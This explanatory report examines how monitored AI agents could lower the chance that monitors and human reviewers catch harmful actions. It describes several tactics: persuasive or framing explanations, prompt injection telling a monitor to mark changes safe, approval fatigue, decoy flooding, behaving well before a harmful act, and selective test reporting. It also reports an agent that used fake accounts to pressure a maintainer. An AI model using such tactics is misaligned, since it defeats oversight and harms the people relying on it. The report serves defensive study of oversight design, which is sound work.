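# Can monitored AI systems manipulate the models and people watching them?

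## What it means for a monitored AI system to manipulate its watchers

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It might search a folder, run a command and use the output to choose the next command. Agents sometimes do damage, so the companies that run them check the agents' actions before they take effect. A monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's activity and flags, blocks or allows it. A reviewer is a person who approves or rejects the agent's actions or investigates what the monitor flags. In this report, "watcher" means either a monitor or a reviewer.

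Watchers work mainly from text, and much of that text comes from the agent. An agent's account of a harmful action might therefore make a watcher less likely to stop the action, whether or not anything in the system aimed at that result.

### One command, from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case involving the company's own coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's machine and some on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

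Claude Code lets some actions through unchecked, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Others, such as a deletion on a shared server, go to the monitor. The monitor first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it would block the command, it checks again, this time reasoning before it answers. A command that fails both checks goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Many other systems are simpler. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software sorts the proposed actions and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them.

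What the watchers can judge depends on what the designers pass along to them.

| What a watcher may see | Who wrote it | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | What the user authorised |
| The proposed action | The agent | What the computer will execute |
| The agent's explanation | The agent | The purpose of the action |
| The agent's reasoning | The agent, while working | Plans that the action alone does not reveal |
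| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, web page or program output | Where a name or a number came from |
| A summary of the session | The agent or another model | An overview of a long record |
| The monitor's verdict (reviewers only) | The monitor | A reason to look closer |

In its original design, Claude Code's monitor received only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision, and removed tool results because they can carry hostile text from outside. Even a bare command, however, contains words the agent chose, such as file names and comments. By August 2026 the monitor also received some facts about the setting, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public or a private destination, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A person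 overseeing an agent may have much more to follow at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists reasoning traces, tool choices, plans and exchanges between software modules among the things an overseer has to follow, which often arrive faster than anyone can read them.

### Counting what a watcher misses

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that a watcher lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Designers can usually lower one by letting the other rise. The quick first pass of Anthropic's monitor missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

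Neither rate isolates the effect of what the agent writes. For that, the same actions have to go before the same watcher with and without the agent's content:

*detection loss = share of harmful actions caught without the content − share caught with it*

Suppose a monitor judges ten harmful commands without the agent's explanations and flags eight, a miss rate of 20%. A fresh copy of the monitor then judges the same ten commands with the explanations attached. It lets through four of the eight that the first copy flagged, but catches one that the first copy missed, because the explanation for that command happens to reveal the harm. The second copy therefore catches five commands, which gives a miss rate of 50% and a detection loss of 30 percentage points.

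Ten commands are far too few to conclude anything. Five verdicts changed, and if each was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as four to one would turn up 37.5% of the time. If the explanations also cut the monitor's false alarms on ten harmless commands from four to one, the monitor has become more lenient overall but separates harmful from harmless commands about as well as before. A designer could catch some of the missed commands again by setting the monitor to flag more readily. If false alarms had stayed at four, the explanations would have made the monitor worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

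Detection loss can also be negative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of small models, found that monitors reading only a model's final output did much worse than monitors that also read its reasoning. Anthropic's own monitor, by contrast, did worse on the 52 cases when the agent's messages and the tool results were restored to its input. So the sign of the effect should be measured in each setting.

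The measured effect also depends on the baseline. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) propose comparing people whose AI argues well for the right decision with people whose AI argues for the wrong one. If good advice helps, the gap between the two groups will be wider than the detection loss, which compares the agent's content with no content.

### Four ways that content can lower detection

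An agent can wear out a reviewer's attention just by asking for approval too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred. In its example, by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is ready to approve anything, including the one request that matters. These numbers illustrate a model of fatigue and do not come from observing people, but the industry recognizes the problem and calls it approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, though most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Since this can work without any single message being misleading, the right test is to compare how reviewers respond to the same harmful action early and late in a session.

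Persuasion works through reasons. In Anthropic's examples, an agent writes that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the thing it is trying to delete is definitely its own. Researchers often separate rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or emotions; *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) follows that usage. The distinction matters less for detection loss, which counts only harmful actions, because an argument that gets a harmful action approved has produced an error however reasonable it sounded. Levy and colleagues point out that a specious argument may also backfire by leaving a reviewer more alert than no argument would.

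Framing steers a judgement without making any argument about the action. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models checked code for security flaws when only the text around the code changed. Some versions credited the code to a principal security engineer, and others to a newly hired junior developer. Others changed the wording of the task or added an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable". These changes had no bearing on whether the code had a flaw, but they shifted the verdicts of all eight models, mostly by changing how willing the models were to flag anything, as in the false-alarm example. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists several in which surrounding text swayed AI security reviewers, and one, on 100 samples, in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on the strongest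 models.

Prompt injection can also manipulate a monitor. It is text, placed in material that a model reads, that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to ignore its previous instructions and run a certain program. Attackers usually aim such lines at the agent, but a monitor is a language model too, and a comment in a file could instruct it to mark the change as safe. The agent doesn't have to write the line or act on it. Copying it from a tool result into something the monitor reads is enough. This doesn't work on human reviewers, who will probably become suspicious if they find a note addressed to "the AI reviewer".

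One sentence can do several of these things. In "As you approved earlier, this routine clean-up only touches stale branches", the claim of earlier approval is an attempt at persuasion, and the word "routine" frames the clean-up as ordinary.

### When the watcher never sees the harm

All four of these effects assume that the watcher can see the harmful act, but often the watcher can't. A permission request for the command `python3 setup.py` looks ordinary because programmers often run such set-up scripts, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example to explain why users cannot make an informed choice, and counts uninformative requests as a factor in 31 of 290 reports. Monitors have the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that when the harm lies in code that a command invokes, the text that most automated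 guards read does not reveal it.

A simple test for telling concealment from manipulation is whether a fully attentive and competent watcher, given the same material, would have caught the action. If so, the material was sufficient and something went wrong in the judging. If not, the action was concealed. A summary can involve either problem. Suppose an agent's summary leaves out a deletion. If a reviewer gets only the summary, the deletion is concealed. If the reviewer also has the full record but trusts the neat summary and never opens the record, the summary has steered them away from the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind about this second case, in which benign-looking summaries exploit automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

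The distinction between concealment and persuasion or framing matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. Countering concealment requires showing the watcher more. The system in *Shall We Approve?*, for example, runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files and reports what changed. But a designer may want to show the watcher less to guard against persuasion and framing.

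### Where such content comes from

Many definitions of manipulation would exclude much of this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four ingredients in proposed definitions (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and no consensus on which are essential. For oversight, it makes sense to define manipulation by its effect, so that content manipulates a watcher if it makes the watcher less likely to catch a harmful action. Under this definition, the content could come about in three main ways.

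Manipulation may be a side effect of ordinary helpful writing. An agent that describes its work clearly and confidently will describe its mistakes that way too. The author names and task descriptions in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues were the kind that normally accompany code at a software company.

Manipulation may be a habit that training rewarded. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired reviewer who approves quickly and accepts any fluent rationale. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the system drifts towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This is an argument about incentives, and the best-known experiment is weak evidence for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on a stand-in for human approval and reported that people then accepted wrong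 answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading passages had been cut so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages at all, so training could reward little more than sounding right. When they fixed these and some smaller problems in the one setting they tried, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that the incentive to mislead is real.

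A newer experiment provides better evidence, though the audience was a model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them almost entirely for moving another model, the juror, towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

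The remaining possibility is a deliberate strategy. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective, which need not imply anything about a mind. Levy and colleagues recount an incident that seems to fit this definition, in which an agent set up fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

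Telling these origins apart is hard even in the laboratory. Wei and colleagues asked their trained models whether claims the models had fabricated were true. Sometimes a model identified a claim as false, which suggests deception, and sometimes it accepted the claim as true. The models also got worse at spotting fabrications as training went on. Researchers can still measure detection loss without knowing the text's origin. They need a set of harmful actions, the accompanying text and a watcher, and the result would be the same if a researcher had written the text.

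The origin of an agent's persuasive writing helps predict what the agent will do next month. A side effect of writing style should stay roughly stable while the style does, and a different reporting format may remove it. A trained habit should grow with more of the same training and shrink if developers change what they reward. A strategic agent can adapt to its watcher. If a company stops showing its monitor the agent's explanations, the agent might move its persuasion into file names or save it for the few actions where it matters most. Detection loss averaged over last month's actions would then be a poor guide to next month's. One test, close to one that Carroll and colleagues discuss, is to change the watcher and see whether the agent's writing changes in a way that preserves its influence.

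### Why so much of the evidence is borrowed

Few studies have directly tested agents and their watchers, and most are recent. In September 2026, Levy and colleagues described the threat that AI persuasion poses to human control as "not yet systematically studied"; older research on social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving access, dealt with human attackers. A month later, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported finding no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. Somewhat more research exists on monitors, but much of it concerns models that grade answers or check code, with no agent involved.

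The rest has to come from older fields. Security teams dealt with large numbers of false alarms long before coding agents existed, and psychologists have studied persuasion, framing and lapses of attention for decades. Their findings concern the same human weaknesses, but the situations differ in ways that could matter. A network alarm doesn't come with an argument for dismissing it, and a persuader in a psychology experiment rarely makes hundreds of requests a day to the same person while having access to that person's files.

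## What theories of detection and persuasion predict

A watcher deciding whether to flag an action is much like a radiologist deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics in the 1950s, describes such decisions. It separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how readily the observer raises the alarm, and the content an agent produces could affect either. The theory does not cover cases where the source of the evidence favours one answer, but economists have built models of persuasion that do.

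### Sensitivity and threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a person on a foggy night trying to judge whether someone is approaching. The sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies, and it is sometimes high even when the street is empty.

For a monitor, the number is how harmful an action looks. In the standard model, the numbers for harmless actions form a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those for harmful actions form another with the same spread and a higher average. Put the harmless average at 0 and use the spread (the standard deviation) as the unit. The harmful average then lies at d′, pronounced "d prime", which measures the watcher's sensitivity. The watcher flags every action whose number exceeds a threshold, c. If Φ(x)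 is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then

*miss rate = Φ(c − d′)*

*false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)*

With d′ = 2 and c = 1, the watcher misses 16% of harmful actions and flags 16% of harmless ones. Raising c to 2 increases the share of harmful actions it misses to 50% and reduces the share of harmless actions it flags to 2.3%.

An agent's content can have the same effect as raising the threshold c. If every action, harmful or not, comes with a reassuring paragraph that lowers its apparent harmfulness by one unit, the watcher behaves exactly as if someone had raised c by one. Content can also shrink d′. It might make only the harmful actions look safer, perhaps because the agent justifies those most carefully. Or it might add variation unrelated to harm, such as jargon that makes some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine.

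| Effect of the content | d′ | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| All actions look safer by one unit | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Only harmful actions look safer by one unit | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Irrelevant variation doubles both spreads | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |

If all actions look safer, the designer can lower the monitor's threshold for flagging and return both misses and false alarms to 16%. If only the harmful actions look safer, lowering the threshold until misses return to 16% would push false alarms to 50%. The designer then has to change what the monitor knows, by removing the misleading content or giving the monitor a way to check it.

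A designer can't choose a remedy from the miss rate alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this complaint about research on vigilance, where psychologists have long treated a falling detection rate as a failure of attention. They point out that false alarms rise when an observer's sensitivity falls, whereas a higher threshold reduces both detections and false alarms. Lower sensitivity does raise false alarms when the evidence gets noisier, but if only the harmful actions change, the false alarm rate stays the same. Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn that if an observer raises almost no false alarms to begin with, lower sensitivity and a higher threshold become impossible to tell apart, because the false alarm rate has no room to fall. Tests of monitors that use only a few easy harmless actions have the same weakness.

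A researcher who knows both rates can solve the formulas for d′. The monitor in the earlier example caught eight of ten harmful commands without the agent's explanations and five with them. If its false alarms also fell from four in ten to one in ten, d′ rose only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.3, but if they stayed at four in ten, d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.25. In these terms, the effects that Shahriar and colleagues found were mostly shifts in threshold.

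The same arithmetic applied to the published rates for Claude Code's monitor gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the quick first pass and 3.6 for both passes together, while c rises from 1.4 to 2.7. The second pass seems to have made the monitor both better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and more reluctant to block actions. But 52 harmful cases is a small sample. When d′ is near 2, an estimate from 50 harmful and 50 harmless actions has a standard error of about 0.3, so a study of that size could easily miss a moderate loss of sensitivity.

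Assuming equal spreads is convenient, but harmful actions probably vary more than harmless ones. Some are obvious, and others look like ordinary set-up scripts. Landy shows that when the spreads differ, the best rule can have two thresholds, so that the observer raises the alarm at both very high and very low values. For a monitored agent, this would mean that a deletion sometimes deserves a second look when the argument that it is safe is unusually polished.

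### Where a rational watcher sets the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with deciding correctly. Landy's formula for the threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

*c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]*

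Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and d′ is 2. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 4.5, and the watcher misses over 99% of harmful actions. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold drops to 2.15, and the watcher misses 56%. The threshold drops to 1, where the watcher misses 16%, only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict, because the rarity of bombs favors a high threshold and the harm from missing one favors a low threshold.

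An agent could raise a rational watcher's threshold by behaving well for a long time. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A watcher who believes that one action in 1,000 is harmful should set the threshold, c, at 1. If a long clean record persuades the watcher that the rate is one in 10,000, c should rise to 2.15, which increases the miss rate from 16% to 56%. The higher threshold is right if the new belief is correct. But if the agent is saving its one harmful action for later, the watcher is now more likely to miss it, even though no message has misled anyone.

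A loss of sensitivity also changes the best threshold, because a watcher with weaker evidence should rely more on the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, cutting d′ from 2 to 1 raises the best threshold from 2.15 to 2.8. The miss rate rises from 56% to 96%, and the false alarm rate falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. Someone who saw only that misses rose and false alarms fell would blame the threshold, although the original problem was weaker evidence.

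When experimenters change the base rate or the rewards, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as the formula requires, according to Landy. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same pattern in all five conditions of an experiment with about 200 people in each. Researchers disagree about the cause. People may misjudge probabilities, or the evidence may not follow a bell curve, in which case their thresholds may be closer to optimal than they seem. If reviewers of AI agents behave similarly, a clean record would lower their vigilance less than the formula requires, but they would also raise it too little when an agent gained access to something valuable.

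### Rare harm and limited attention

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector caught every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, but only 2% would be real at a rate of one per 1,000.

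Axelsson expected a security officer to stop trusting the alarms once half of them were false, if not sooner. He based this figure on studies of places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in intrusion detection. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still treat the base-rate problem he described as a main cause of alert fatigue, and cite one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were traced to true attacks.

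Suppose a monitored agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve points to a harmful action. If reviewers have time for only 50 of the 109 alerts and choose them at random, they will catch about 4 of the 10 harmful actions, even if they never misjudge an alert they read. The monitor and reviewers together therefore miss nearly 60% of the harmful actions, compared with 10% for the monitor alone.

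A monitor that misses more can do better here. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate for its two-pass monitor. At those rates, the same 10,000 actions would produce about 48 alerts. The reviewers could read all of them and catch about 8 harmful actions. They could get a similar result from the first monitor by reading its 50 most suspicious alerts, if it scores alerts instead of just flagging them.

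Flooding the monitor with false alarms would undo much of this. Suppose the agent also takes 100 harmless actions that look suspicious. The first monitor now raises 209 alerts, and reviewers who read 50 at random catch about 2 harmful actions instead of 4. Ranking the alerts won't help if the decoys look more suspicious than the harmful actions. A limit on blocked actions, like Claude Code's, makes flooding harder, though each stop takes up a person's limited time.

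The idea of hiding among false alarms is old. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that someone trying to defeat an electronic alarm should do it during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, mathematically model an attacker who sends harmless feints to overload the operators of an industrial plant. For example, repeated login attempts with the wrong password might distract them from a slow change in a reactor's temperature.

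In the simplest version of the model, an operator drops the current alert whenever a new one arrives. If alerts arrive at random, at an average of one per inspection, the operator has a 37% chance of finishing an inspection before the next alert. Doubling either the arrival rate or the time each inspection takes reduces that chance to 14%, because the result depends only on the product of the two. An agent that writes explanations twice as long could strain a reviewer as much as one that asks twice as often, if the reviewer has to read the explanations to decide.

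Huang and Zhu's defence makes some incoming alerts less noticeable, for example by muting them, until the operator has finished. Hiding the next three alerts raises the 37% to 98% and the 14% to 86%, but one of the hidden alerts may be the real attack. In the simulations, software that learned when to hide alerts cut the modelled cost of attacks by up to 20%. The benefit disappeared when feints cost the attacker a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the total. That case is more worrying for AI agents, which can produce suspicious-looking but harmless actions with very little effort. The 20% also depends on assumed salaries, losses and inspection times, and on a rule that efficiency falls once too many alerts pile up. The operators were simulated too, so the result doesn't measure how much attention a real person would lose.

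### Persuading a watcher who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much someone who controls the evidence can gain when the audience is fully rational and knows how the evidence is produced. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

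The example carries over to an agent that wants approval for risky actions, only 30% of which are safe. The watcher approves an action if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without further information, the watcher rejects everything. If a test reveals whether each action is safe, the watcher approves the 30% that are.

The agent can do better with a weaker test. Suppose it chooses one that passes every safe action and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 actions, the test passes all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The watcher knows all this and concludes that an action that passed is 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval. (If the watcher would refuse at exactly 50%, a slightly stricter test would raise the probability above that.) The watcher approves the 60 actions that passed and rejects the other 40, all unsafe.

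| What the watcher learns, per 100 actions | Approved | Unsafe actions approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The result of a perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The result of the agent's preferred test | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The share of unsafe actions the watcher catches falls from 100% with no report to 57% with the agent's preferred test, even though no report is false and the watcher makes no mistake in reasoning. The watcher is no worse off by its own standard, because approving 30 safe actions it would otherwise have rejected makes up for approving 30 unsafe ones.

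That standard treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, which few companies would do for dangerous actions. A watcher who considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong refusal would want 90% confidence that an action is safe before approving it. Even with its best test, the agent could then win at most 33 approvals, about 3 of them unsafe. The agent gains because the watcher is easily satisfied, so requiring more certainty removes most of the gain.

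The result also depends on commitment, meaning that the agent chooses a test in advance and can't change it or hide the outcome. An agent that can't commit and has only unverifiable claims to offer gains nothing by making them. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) illustrates this with the same courtroom. If the prosecutor can only talk, the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. Similarly, if the words "this action is safe" won approval, the agent would write them about every action, so they would carry no information and a rational watcher in this example should give them no weight.

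Real agents fall somewhere between the two. A company that uses the same model for months can measure how often the model's reports are right, which gives the watcher something like knowledge of the rule. A habit fixed by training would also act as a kind of commitment. An agent that adapts to its watcher provides neither, since it may report honestly while the company is measuring and differently afterwards.

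The outcome depends heavily on whether the watcher knows the agent's reporting rule. Suppose the agent quietly reruns a failed test up to twice and reports only a pass, and an unsafe action has an independent three-in-seven chance of passing each run. About 81% of unsafe actions will pass at least once. A watcher who believes the test was run once will approve 87 of 100 actions, 57 of them unsafe. A watcher who knows about the reruns will calculate that an action with a reported pass is only 35% likely to be safe, and will reject every action.

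*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can hold back results can do as well as one with full commitment, even though the receiver knows that it may be withholding something. This requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has some response the sender likes no better than the outcomes it is aiming for. For an agent that always wants approval, rejection is such a response. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the sender can no longer count on the full gain if both the gain exceeds what full disclosure would bring, as 60 approvals exceed 30, and the receiver is seriously unsure whether the sender could run more experiments. So removing commitment does not by itself protect the watcher, and the result depends partly on what the watcher believes about tests it hasn't seen.

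### When silence counts as bad news

A watcher can do much better when the agent holds evidence that it can withhold but can't forge. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the central argument in 1981. Suppose an agent's actions fall into five equally common groups, with a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of being safe. The agent has a record proving which group each action belongs to, and it always wants the watcher to be more confident that the action is safe.

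If the agent showed no records, the watcher would rate every action at the average, 50%. The agent would then gain by showing the records for the 90% and 70% groups. That would lower the average for actions without a record to 30%, so the agent would gain by showing the 50% group's records too. The average would then fall to 20%, and the agent would show the 30% group's records as well. Only the worst group's records would stay hidden, so the watcher could infer that any action without a record belonged to that group. To get this result, the watcher only needs to treat a missing record as the worst possible record. In the earlier example, the agent would reveal the truth about every action and win 30 approvals instead of 60.

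The argument applies only to claims that the watcher can check. Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages, so it can check an agent's claim that the user approved deleting a branch. It can't determine from the command alone whether anyone still needs the branch. An agent's confident statement about that isn't evidence, and the lack of one shouldn't count against the agent.

Disclosure can also fail when honest agents sometimes have nothing to show. Suppose 90 of 100 actions are safe and a conclusive record exists for only half of all actions. The agent shows the records of 45 safe actions. It shows no record for the other 45 safe actions or for any of the 10 unsafe ones. An action without a shown record is still 82% likely to be safe, so a watcher who requires 50% confidence approves all of them, including the 10 unsafe ones. A watcher who requires 90% stops all 10 but also rejects 45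 safe actions. The designer can reduce this problem by having the system create records automatically, so that a missing record is a good reason for suspicion.

A similar problem arises when the agent decides which evidence exists. If it never runs the revealing test, it has no bad result to withhold, and the watcher faces the same problem as with the prosecutor who chose the investigation. The watcher would have to choose the test, or at least see a log of every test the agent ran. The watcher also has to be willing to refuse requests with missing evidence. If a reviewer approves them to avoid holding up the work, the agent has no reason to supply the evidence.

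### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these models can predict how much a particular paragraph from an agent will change a particular watcher's decisions. Signal detection theory can't derive d′ and c from the text, so they have to be measured. The persuasion models give definite numbers only because they assume a perfectly rational watcher who knows the base rate and the agent's aims.

Real watchers could depart from those numbers in either direction. Suppose 30% of actions are safe and the AI system simply says that every action is safe. A perfectly rational watcher would approve none of them, while one that believes whatever it reads would approve them all, including the unsafe ones. Where a tired reviewer or a given language model falls between 0% and 100% has to be measured, and the two may differ.

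## Field studies of alert fatigue in security teams

A security operations centre is an in-house or outside team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts spend much of the day deciding whether automated alerts matter, so their work is a close precedent for reviewing an AI agent's actions. Researchers have interviewed analysts, counted their alerts and, in one recent study, traced what happens to the rules that produce the alerts.

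### From detection rule to closed case

A detection rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as one machine contacting hundreds of others within a few seconds. Software checks the organisation's logs against the rule and raises an alert when it finds a match. A central system gathers alerts from different tools, combines related ones and ranks them. A junior analyst looks through the surrounding records and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it to a more experienced colleague. The analyst often needs facts that the alert doesn't contain, such as what the machine is for and whether someone has recently changed it.

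In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and reconstructed an attack from November 2021. At 3:42 a.m. an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password, without setting off any rule. Two minutes later the attacker had downloaded three files and was using the server to probe machines elsewhere on the internet. The probing set off a rule because the server had contacted 250 machines within five seconds.

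The attack had produced 1,101 alerts by the time an analyst noticed and cut the server off at 7:11. About an hour later, the team confirmed that one of the files was malicious. That evening, the team blocked outside access to the database software on some other servers. Six weeks passed before the team had a copy of the server ready for forensic analysis.

The delay of almost three and a half hours happened at night, so fatigue may not explain it. Across the centre's records, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer people at night, so these records don't show whether analysts were inattentive or absent.

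The term "alert fatigue" is also used for two different problems. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) uses it for having more alerts than analysts can investigate, which can happen even when every analyst is attentive. Others use it for a decline in attention. Ranking the alerts better would help an overloaded team, but an analyst who has stopped paying attention may dismiss a real attack even if it is ranked first.

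### What "99% false positives" meant

The best-known interview study is *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). They surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of them in the UK. Senior managers the researchers knew helped recruit participants, so the sample was not random. In the survey, 14 of 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

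The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate from memory. The analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. Survey participants' figures for their own work varied widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 turned out to be a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. One is a false alarm, where a rule fires although nothing relevant to security has happened. The other is a benign trigger, where the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. At one centre, the rules that flagged outdated versions of Java were right every time, but they produced a large number of alerts because many of the centre's customers ran those versions.

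Some alerts are hard to classify. A rule against database attacks looked for the words "drop table", a command that deletes data. It fired whenever one customer, a shop, sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words.

The difference also matters for AI monitoring. A more accurate monitor would not flag a harmless command just because a comment in it contains the word "delete". But to avoid flagging a real deletion that the user asked for, the monitor needs access to the user's request.

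Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% were mostly benign triggers. The interviews support this only loosely, since the clearest statement that benign triggers dominate came from an incident responder at a different centre. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may still help explain a disagreement in the research. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed security staff who did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Those staff could have received thousands of benign triggers and still said this if they considered them correct alerts.

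Incentives as well as fatigue influenced these analysts' decisions. Some centres judge their staff by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Several participants described the opposite incentive at firms that monitor other companies' networks, where analysts forwarded doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring a fine if they kept quiet. Analysts can therefore become more or less likely to raise an alarm for reasons unrelated to attention.

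### Counting alerts and missed attacks

With help from two of the centre's analysts, Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause, which gives a count that interviews can't provide.

| Cause of the alert | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% | The hijacked database server |
| Failed attack | 27.4% | An outsider scanning the network for a way in |
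| Benign trigger | 48.9% | A security firm testing the network under contract |
| Unknown | 23.7% | No clear evidence either way |

The share of benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. But it includes about 2.6 million messages reporting that logging had failed, which were never warnings of an attack. Some harmless causes were hard to find even for people inside the organisation. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and not documented.

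The centre received about 25,000 alerts a day in this period. Software handled 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds per alert. The true load was higher, since the data cover only one network-monitoring tool. Even a very attentive team of nine could not have investigated every alert.

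It is much harder to establish whether the overload caused analysts to miss attacks. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. It discovered seven through the tool's alerts and four by other means, such as a report from the owner of a stolen account. The tool had raised no relevant alert for any of those four. With only 11 attacks, the tool's real miss rate could plausibly be between 11% and 69%.

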